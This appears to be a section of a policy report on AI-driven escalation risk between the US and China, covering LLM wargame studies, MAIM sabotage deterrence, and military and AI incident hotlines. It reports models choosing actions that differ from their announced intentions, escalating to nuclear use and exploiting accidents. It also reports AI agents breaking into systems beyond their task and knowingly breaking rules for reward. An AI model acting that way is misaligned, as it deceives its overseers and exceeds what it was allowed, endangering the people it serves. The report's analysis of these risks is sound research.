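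Lamparth and colleagues also gave their Taiwan game to three models, so they could compare models with human players, which Rivera and colleagues could not. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to use the AI weapon more often than the experts did, though only for automatic targeting, and all three models chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The models also behaved much the same whether they were playing pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so they were poor substitutes for real officials.

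Those models are long obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, each as the leader of a fictional nuclear superpower. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next move and announced what they intended to do. They then privately and simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and the program occasionally replaced it with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

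In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefields. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the options were concessions of some sort, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Without a time limit, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other two models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

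Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions and got less escalatory answers. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises and conflicts, and varied each by changing the country that needed advice or adding sentences about what was at stake. Eight models, four of them Chinese, answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

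The models also gave inconsistent answers when the same question was repeated. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to justify.

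Payne's findings and those of Jensen and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Payne counted games rather than individual choices, and an average game had about 31 choices. A 2% chance repeated 31 times gives a 47% chance of the event happening at least once. Differences in design probably explain the rest. Payne's models gained and lost territory from turn to turn, every game produced a winner, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again, whereas Jensen and colleagues' models made only one decision and had nothing to win.

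War games can expose weaknesses in a model, such as a tendency to make rash choices near a deadline, and they disprove any general claim that AI advisers are naturally cautious. But they can't show how likely a real government is to go to war on AI advice, because nobody dies in them and the models face no consequences. The lists of options given to the models also leave out much of what diplomats do. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

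Wording can also change the results. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that describing the situation in terms of norms greatly reduced escalation. An army could use these effects to make its AI tools more careful, but a model that passes a test worded one way might fail the same test worded another way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model won't escalate catastrophically in military use.

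An overly cautious AI could also be dangerous. The National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024) describes a Taiwan war game in which an AI played more cautiously than the human participants. China backed down against the humans but invaded Taiwan in the final turn against the AI. A single game proves very little, but a government that relied on an AI adviser would have trouble deterring an enemy that knew the adviser was too cautious.

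This matters only if commanders follow the AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each had to identify a military target with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. The study found some evidence that the cadets were better than the public at judging how far to trust the AI. That is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a survey, and an exhausted officer with ten minutes to decide might find it much harder to reject a confidently worded AI recommendation.

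### Cyberattacks and runaway systems

Cyberattacks are hard to interpret even when people carry them out. Investigators may need weeks to find out who was responsible, and a hacker who has broken into a network to steal secrets can often disable it as well. Powerful models that anyone can download, such as GLM 5.3, make the attacker harder to identify, because an attack by a Chinese model could be the work of the Chinese army, a criminal gang or another government that wanted China blamed.

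Suppose ports and railways on the American west coast stop working during a standoff over Taiwan. The US military needs them to send supplies across the Pacific, so officials suspect an invasion is about to begin. Investigators find traces of a Chinese AI model, and the president has to decide whether to act before the investigation is finished. If the failure also affected communications with nuclear forces, commanders might fear a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force.

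An AI agent could carry out a cyberattack that nobody ordered by breaking into systems its operators never told it to touch while it worked on some other task. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory disabled an American power company, Beijing could truthfully say it had not ordered the attack, but a guilty government would say the same. To prove its innocence, Beijing might have to hand over records of a model that it regarded as a national secret.

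Payne's games contained a simple version of this problem, because only the side that had an accident knew it was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident had opened a "madman" window, since its opponent might now expect GPT-5.2 to escalate unpredictably. Accidents also caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other, and the program turned both into a full attack.

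An undetected hack could make leaders overconfident. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides would then expect to win, the attacker because of its access and the victim because it didn't know about the breach.

Governments have so far kept their responses to cyberattacks well short of war. The Russian malware NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage worldwide in 2017, and the United States and its allies responded by publicly blaming Russia, imposing sanctions and filing criminal charges. But they had months to decide, and no one thought the malware was the opening move of an invasion. The same attack during a Taiwan crisis would be much more dangerous. A prompt alert from the country whose AI system had escaped could greatly reduce that danger, especially if it included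 technical details the other side could check.

### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A preventive attack is an attack that a country makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell showed how preventive war can happen even between governments that understand each other perfectly. Because war is destructive, both sides would usually prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. But a country that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will respect the settlement once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

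Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 1 per period, such as control of a region's trade. A war would permanently give the whole prize to the winner and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Both countries value a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff today. A payoff of 1 in every period is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

If two rival countries each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war, each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period from it, so fighting now is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 to each. If they shared the prize equally, each would get 5.0.

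Now suppose that the country's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 in the next period because its rival is advancing faster. The most that the rival can offer it today is the whole of this period's prize, worth 1. After that, the country could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period by fighting, so the rival can keep the peace by leaving it just that much. A share received every period from the next one onward is worth nine times that share today, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Fighting now is worth 4.0, so the country attacks.

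It would not attack over a small decline. If its chance were going to fall only to 0.45, waiting could yield 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15, slightly more than the 4.0 from fighting. The two options are equal when its later chance, p, satisfies 1 + 9 × (p − 0.1) = 4.0, which gives p ≈ 0.43.

Better communication would not remove this motive, because both governments in the example already know the odds and the costs. The rising country could use a hotline to promise generous treatment, and might mean it, but it could break the promise just as easily. Even the most generous promise it would have reason to keep would not be enough to prevent war. With a 0.8 chance of winning, it could later get 0.7 per period by fighting, so it would give up at most 0.3 to avoid a war. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 to the declining country, less than the 4.0 it could expect from fighting now.

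The declining country would have no motive to attack if fighting caused each side losses of more than 0.4 per period. It would do better to accept this period's prize and wait, even if it expected to have no chance at all later. A nuclear war would cause vastly greater losses, which is the best reason to doubt that either the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Superintelligence does not exist yet, many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction, and an attacker could not be sure of destroying its rival's AI programme. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might accept such a risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving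 themselves.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence carries a significant risk of war unless a country's adversaries don't understand the technology's importance, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Such a project is unlikely to stay secret because it needs enormous data centres. It is more plausible that China believes it can still win, since its developers are currently only months behind. If it does, the closeness of the race helps prevent war, and an American policy that destroyed China's hope of catching up would make a preventive attack more tempting.

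Taiwan might be the first target of such an attack. A blockade of the island would cut off most new advanced chips without requiring China to attack the American mainland, as strikes on data centres in Virginia or Texas would. But existing chips would keep running, and the United States has far more of them, so a blockade would have to come early in a race to do China much good and could lock in the American advantage if it came late.

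### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI company Scale AI) proposed a way to turn the fear of a rival's breakthrough into a form of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

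Under MAIM, any country that seemed about to gain total dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Countries would know this in advance, so they would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that the main activity to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

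The proposal makes some sense when applied to the worked example, where the declining country could only fight or wait. Sabotage would let it keep its chance of winning from falling, and if it could do that easily, it would not need a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

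Critics doubt that sabotage could be so precise. An attack that is too weak only delays the project, and one strong enough to stop it may look like the start of a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND Corporation researcher who had previously criticised MAIM, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, but it also warns that only the threat of missile strikes would remain if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other covert sabotage.

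Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is easy to disrupt. The data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful country could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also want governments to agree in advance on a series of escalating responses. A small act of sabotage would then warn the other side of what might follow, and a country that ignored every warning would at least reveal its intentions.

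Another objection is that governments may not know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. A government with poor intelligence might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad information would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that their plan includes inspections and other verification. Another critic, David Abecassis, warned that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years.

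In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise their argument as being that retaliation would be less reliable and victims might not know who had attacked them. They respond that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker, because sabotage stops the project beforehand and a developer who expects it will be deterred whoever might be responsible.

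That reply is right about deterrence but doesn't address what happens after a training run fails. Runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty hardware, and under MAIM the country affected would see every failure as possible sabotage. To be ready to act, each country would have to keep hackers inside the other's data centres in peacetime, and a country that found them could not tell whether they were there as a warning or to prepare for war. Developers would also have to leave their projects somewhat exposed, even though they have good reasons to protect them from thieves and terrorists.

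Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that governments would consider sabotage if they believed a rival was about to dominate them, with or without a written doctrine for it, but less persuasively that the sabotage would stay limited. Agreed warnings and inspections are the parts of their plan most likely to keep the peace, but they require the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to work without at first.

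### How quickly AI could shift power

A preventive attack makes sense only if the attacker expects to become much weaker quickly. In the worked example, a sudden fall in a country's chance of winning a war, from 0.5 to 0.2, leads to war. If the same fall took place in six steps of 0.05, one per period, the country would never want to fight, because its rival could compensate it for each small loss. At the first step, waiting is worth up to 4.15 and fighting 4.0. At the last, when the country's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.25 to 0.2, waiting is worth up to 1.9 and fighting 1.5.

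Many scholars expect AI to spread slowly enough for this. According to Rendall and colleagues, these scholars argue that even brilliant inventions have to pass through procurement and production before armed forces can use them. Spies may also steal a breakthrough before its owner has gained much from it. Fearon himself doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

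AI researchers are less confident that change will be gradual. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a takeoff could quickly turn today's narrow gap between the United States and China into an enormous one.

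Sceptics are probably right that better AI models won't shift the overall military balance, at least for the next few years, because a model doesn't build shipyards or train submarine crews. Hacking is an exception, because a new model can change a country's hacking abilities within weeks and without any factories. An advantage in hacking alone would not win a war between nuclear powers, but it might make a government worry about its early-warning systems.

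Gradual change is also reassuring only if both governments expect it. A leader decides whether to attack based on an estimate of the future, so one who wrongly expects a fall to 0.2 has the same reason to fight as one who is right. Analysts' estimates of the current gap between the two countries differ by several months, and no one can measure what the gap will be in three years. Chinese officials can also read what the heads of American companies say publicly about the prospect of a sudden leap. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written about doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month.

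*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to crush them. It concludes that this would be very difficult if they were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and wanted to use it, but much more feasible if they were uncertain. The worked example leads to a similar conclusion. The declining country will keep the peace if it expects at least a third of the prize in every later period. After a fall to 0.2, its rival would rather fight than give it a third. After a fall to 0.3, the rival would give up as much as 0.4, so a promise of a third could be enough if the declining country had some reason to believe it.

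## Military crisis channels and rules for encounters

Most of the ways AI rivalry could lead to war begin with a mistake, and a government that has made one may want to explain itself before the other side responds. A crisis channel is a standing line between governments or militaries for such emergencies. Encounter rules set out how pilots and ships' crews should behave near each other, to make mistakes less likely. The United States and China have had crisis channels since 1998 and encounter rules since 2014, but Beijing has often refused to talk when Washington most wanted to.

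### How a crisis channel works

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union built the best-known crisis channel. During the crisis, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The "hotline" opened in 1963 and was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone. Each side typed in its own language, and the other side translated. Operators staffed both ends day and night and tested the line every hour. Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that text had the advantage of giving leaders time to read a message carefully before replying.

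President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty off the Egyptian coast. He told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The message was specific, it came from someone who could speak for the whole government, and Soviet forces could check it by watching what the aircraft did.

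The American and Chinese militaries have the Defense Telephone Link, a secure line between the Pentagon and China's defence ministry that they agreed to set up in 2008. It works more like an appointment system than a hotline. The US Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out the procedure. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal naming the caller, the person the caller wants to reach, the reason, and a preferred and an alternative time. The proposal should normally arrive 48 hours before the call. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours and may decline.

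In a crisis, a caller can skip the 48 hours' notice, and either side can offer a substitute if the right official is unavailable. The two sides can use an ordinary phone line if the secure one fails. But the 24-hour limit for replies does not get shorter, and the whole procedure is voluntary.

The person who answers may also have little authority. The American defence secretary passes the president's orders to the armed forces, but China's defence minister commands no troops and mainly handles relations with foreign militaries. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, gives the orders. A warning to the minister must therefore be passed further up before it can stop anyone from firing. Freeman and McFarland explain that the Chinese system is designed to send information down, not up, and that a junior officer who talked to Americans could be accused of being under foreign influence.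 So nobody talks until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

### The US–China channels

| Arrangement | Begun | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' line** | 1998 | The two presidents | Direct, secure calls |
| **Military Maritime Consultative Agreement** | 1998 | Naval and air officers | Regular meetings to review encounters at sea and in the air |
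| **Defense Telephone Link** | 2008, with video since 2015 | Defence chiefs and senior officers | Scheduled and emergency calls |
| **Notification of major military activities** | 2014 | The two defence ministries | Voluntary notice of important activities |
| **Rules of behaviour** | 2014, extended to aircraft encounters in 2015 | Ships' crews and pilots | Safe conduct during encounters |
| **Cybercrime hotline** | 2016 | Law enforcement and security officials | Urgent cyber cases |
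| **Crisis communications working group** | 2020 | Defence officials and officers | Talks on how to communicate in a crisis |
| **Theatre commanders' calls** | 2024 | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and Chinese regional commanders | Contact between the officers whose forces meet |

Calls between theatre commanders fill an important gap by connecting the officers who would know most about a clash near Taiwan. China divides its forces among five regional commands, with the Eastern covering Taiwan and the Southern covering the South China Sea. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, held the first call with the Southern commander in September 2024. He met the Eastern commander, Yang Zhibin, at a conference in Canada shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026). In a crisis, however, a Chinese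 commander would probably still need permission from Beijing to pick up the phone.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet crews used to harass each other at sea, sometimes dangerously. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two different Soviet warships within two days. Serious incidents became less common after the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which prohibited crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, shining searchlights at their bridges, or getting in the way of their formations. Crews also had to signal their intentions in an agreed code, and naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

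A 1998 agreement between the United States and China set up meetings between their militaries but no rules for encounters. The two militaries added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in a 2014 memorandum, and an annex on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Under the rules, crews should identify themselves, keep a safe distance, and avoid aiming weapons or targeting radar at each other. The rules are not legally binding, and they set no minimum distance between aircraft, so a pilot who passes very close can claim to have judged the distance safe.

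The 1972 agreement did not set a minimum distance either, so the lack of one probably doesn't explain why the 1972 agreement worked better. Washington and Moscow generally accepted each other's right to sail and fly on the high seas, whereas Beijing objects to much of what American forces do near its coast, especially surveillance. At talks in Hawaii in November 2025 under the 1998 agreement, officers reviewed typical encounters and the rules of behaviour, but the Chinese side also criticised American patrols in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, according to Particle.news' *U.S., China Wrap Hawaii Maritime Talks, Set 2026 MMCA Follow-Up*. The Soviet Union behaved in much the same way when it disputed an American right. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters Moscow claimed in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage.

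The rules of 2014 and 2015 did not prevent a surge in dangerous flying. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The total was nearly 300 including intercepts of allied aircraft. Both the counts and the category are the Pentagon's own, but in some cases it released video of Chinese fighters flying within metres of American aircraft.

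American officials reported fewer dangerous intercepts after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. This suggests that the earlier intercepts were mostly a result of policy rather than reckless pilots, and that an instruction from Xi can do more for air safety than a written code.

### The record in crises

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, yet Freeman and McFarland report that he waited 12 hours for China's foreign ministry to answer his call. The South China Morning Post observes that the collision exposed the limits of the maritime agreement the two countries had signed only three years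 earlier. China released the crew through ordinary diplomacy, after Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

The leaders' line had already failed once, in 1999, when President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Bill Clinton's call after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cut off military communications in protest, Teng and Abbugao (2024) report, and fired ballistic missiles into the waters around the island. It also suspended the maritime safety meetings. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. The two militaries were therefore out of contact during one of the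 most dangerous weeks in the Taiwan Strait for decades.

Austin tried to use the Defense Telephone Link in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon. According to Freeman and McFarland, American officials believed the line existed for this kind of incident. China's defence ministry refused the call and said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks. The refusal did not violate the 2015 procedure, which lets either side decline a call.

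Two close encounters followed within months. The US military said that in May 2023 a Chinese fighter crossed in front of an American surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and that days later a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one. Beijing blamed the United States for deliberately provoking risk by sending ships near China's shores, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025). That June, China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to hold talks with Austin in Singapore. Li had been under American sanctions since 2018 for buying Russian weapons, so Beijing had a more specific complaint than the lack of a proper atmosphere.

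At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed to restart high-level military talks. The talks were first interrupted a year later, in November 2024, when China's defence minister declined to meet Austin (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). A year after that, Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, met the same minister in Malaysia. Hegseth said they had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" any problems, according to the magazine The Watch. In July 2026, a Pentagon official speaking at the Chinese embassy described communication between the two militaries as "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026).

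The channels mostly work in good times, and China closes them when relations deteriorate, but they did work once in a tense period. In autumn 2020, rumours spread that the Trump administration might attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea before the American election. The South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* describes a meeting of the new crisis communications working group at about that time. Milley also used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland count this as a success.

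### Why Beijing withholds contact

Chinese officials treat military contact as a benefit that Washington has to earn. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) quotes Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesperson, as saying that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while adding forces in the region. Beijing blames the danger mainly on the American military presence near China and Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests. It therefore sees procedures for close encounters as a distraction from the question of why American aircraft are there. At the embassy event in July 2026, Ambassador Xie Feng welcomed the better relations but named four red lines for Washington, including Taiwan.

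Chinese scholars also make a more strategic argument. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who contends that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military power, whereas the United States and China are not. He argues that the weaker country cannot be as open as the stronger one, because uncertainty about its forces and intentions helps protect it. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University similarly argues that Beijing puts a higher priority on building up its ability to retaliate and keeping it secret than on reassuring the other side. If they are right, China may become more willing to talk as its forces grow.

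Freeman and McFarland suggest that China may also use silence as a tactic in a crisis. Chinese military writers have described crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and the armed forces' concept of "effective control" includes deliberate escalation. Silence can be useful because it leaves American officials guessing and puts pressure on them to make the first concession. Other delays may come from a slow bureaucracy.

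Beijing seems to talk when it wants information or reassurance, and to withhold contact when it wants to register a protest. China accepted the call in 2020, when it feared that an American attack was close and wanted to know Washington's intentions. It refused in 2023, when the balloon had already been shot down and Austin mainly wanted to explain the American action. A purely bureaucratic explanation fits this record poorly, because it implies that China would have refused both calls. The pattern is slightly reassuring, since a call matters most when one side really fears war. But it rests on very few cases, and a crisis over Taiwan would combine fear of an attack with a political grievance.

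Chinese opinion isn't uniform either. Carnegie found that some scholars there see the value of military exchanges.

### The case for keeping the channels

Freeman and McFarland think Washington should stop relying on Beijing to answer in an emergency but keep the channels open. Meetings in calm periods let officers discuss close encounters before the next one happens, and negotiations over hotlines have often helped the two countries repair relations after a crisis. The talks that produced the 1998 hotline between the countries' leaders, for instance, began after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996.

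Freeman and McFarland would add channels that Beijing has less reason to suspend. They suggest reviving the kind of quiet, regular talks that American and Chinese diplomats held in the 1950s, when the two governments did not recognise each other and President Dwight Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons. They also propose a permanent, non-political coordinator in Washington whom Chinese officials could get to know. Turnover in Beijing would still be a problem. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled two successive former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, for corruption.

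The risk analyst Christian Ruhl has proposed a text-only line, which may be the most practical idea. It would be easier than a voice line to protect from wartime damage, and Chinese officers would not have to improvise in conversation with Americans. Under Ruhl's proposal, the receiving side could also confirm that a message had arrived without formally replying. A junior officer could do this without committing the government to anything. The message might still calm the receiving side, as Johnson's did in 1967, even if its leaders took two days to decide how to respond.

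### The 2026 memorandum on crisis communication

After the September 2026 summit, Beijing announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this separately from the summit's eight numbered results and from the new line for AI incidents. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also attributes the promise to the Chinese foreign ministry and says the ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

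The crisis communications working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, with Cynthia Carras leading the American side and Senior Colonel Wang Wei the Chinese. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to the Pentagon summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) emphasises avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, and neither account mentions a signing.

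The delay may come mainly from Washington. Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profil*, relays a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the Trump administration had slowed the negotiations, and that the two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and neither government appears to have announced a signing by 6 December. They could sign at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where they are expected to meet again (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

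A memorandum that only affirmed the value of communication would add little to the agreements of 2008, 2014 and 2015. It would be more useful if it shortened the 24-hour limit for replies in a crisis and required a duty officer to confirm every urgent message. A promise to keep the line open during political disputes would help even more, but it is also the hardest term for China to accept, because refusing to communicate is a form of protest that does it little harm.

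### Uncrewed and autonomous vehicles

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, about 90 kilometres from the Philippine port of Subic Bay. The crew of the Bowditch, an American survey ship, had been about to recover the drone and radioed to ask for it back. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages and then ignored them. The Defense Telephone Link seems to have played no part. Beijing said its sailors had picked up an unidentified object to protect passing ships, and returned the drone five days later.

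The Chinese crew would have taken a far greater risk by seizing a boat with American sailors aboard. Because drones are cheap and carry no crew, each side can interfere with the other's with little immediate risk. Lawyers also disagree over whether a drone has a warship's immunity from seizure, because international law defines a warship partly by its crew.

Encounter rules also assume that someone is aboard. The ban on dazzling a ship's bridge does not apply to a boat without a bridge. A pilot can judge a safe distance from experience, but a programmer has to give the software a number or some other exact test. A radio warning may reach a remote operator or a machine that nobody is watching, and the side that sent it often can't tell which.

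Crisis channels are too slow to stop a clash between machines. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 100 metres per second, close a one-kilometre gap in five seconds, while each side has a full day to reply on the Defense Telephone Link. A call afterwards could still persuade each side not to send more vehicles into the same area. To prevent the first shot, governments would have to agree on the rules beforehand and build them into the machines' software.

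Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, proposed doing this through an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement. Governments would agree in advance how their autonomous vehicles should behave near one another. For example, they might require an uncrewed boat to broadcast that it has no crew and to turn away from anything that comes within 500 metres, and they might forbid its software to treat jamming alone as an attack. In the imagined clash near Taiwan, the jamming rule would have kept the American boats' software from counting the loss of their radios as further evidence of an attack.

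An agreement on rules for encounters would not require either side to reveal its code, because the other side's crews and radar operators could see whether a vehicle followed the rules. That makes it easier to check than a limit on what an AI model can do. But an opponent could also learn from a fixed rule how far it can go. If every American boat turned away at 500 metres, Chinese captains could herd the boats out of an area just by approaching them. Each government would also want different rules for wartime, and would have to trust the vehicle or a distant operator to switch at the right time.

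Beijing might object that such an agreement, like the code for crewed ships, would legitimise American patrols near its coast. But it also has reason to want one, because China flies military drones around Taiwan and near Japan, and a malfunction could start a fight that Chinese leaders had not chosen. The two militaries could start by reviewing encounters that involved a drone, and discussing what each side had expected it to do, at the meetings they already hold under the 1998 agreement.

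## The AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel

At the Washington summit of September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on two arrangements for dealing with AI accidents that begin inside private companies. The AI Dialogue is a series of official talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and the AI incident channel is a line on which each government would alert the other to serious AI incidents. A military hotline is of little use for these accidents because the military may not hear of them first. If an AI agent from a laboratory in San Francisco broke into a Chinese power company, the Pentagon might find out no sooner than Beijing did. Ten weeks after the summit, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

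### From Geneva to New York

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, so its leaders specialized in relations with the United States rather than in technology. In separate accounts published afterward, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

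The two governments planned a second round that summer but never held it. Asia Society reports that both the Geneva channel and the State Department post ended with the change of administration in January 2025. Trump's officials showed little urgency about replacing them. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

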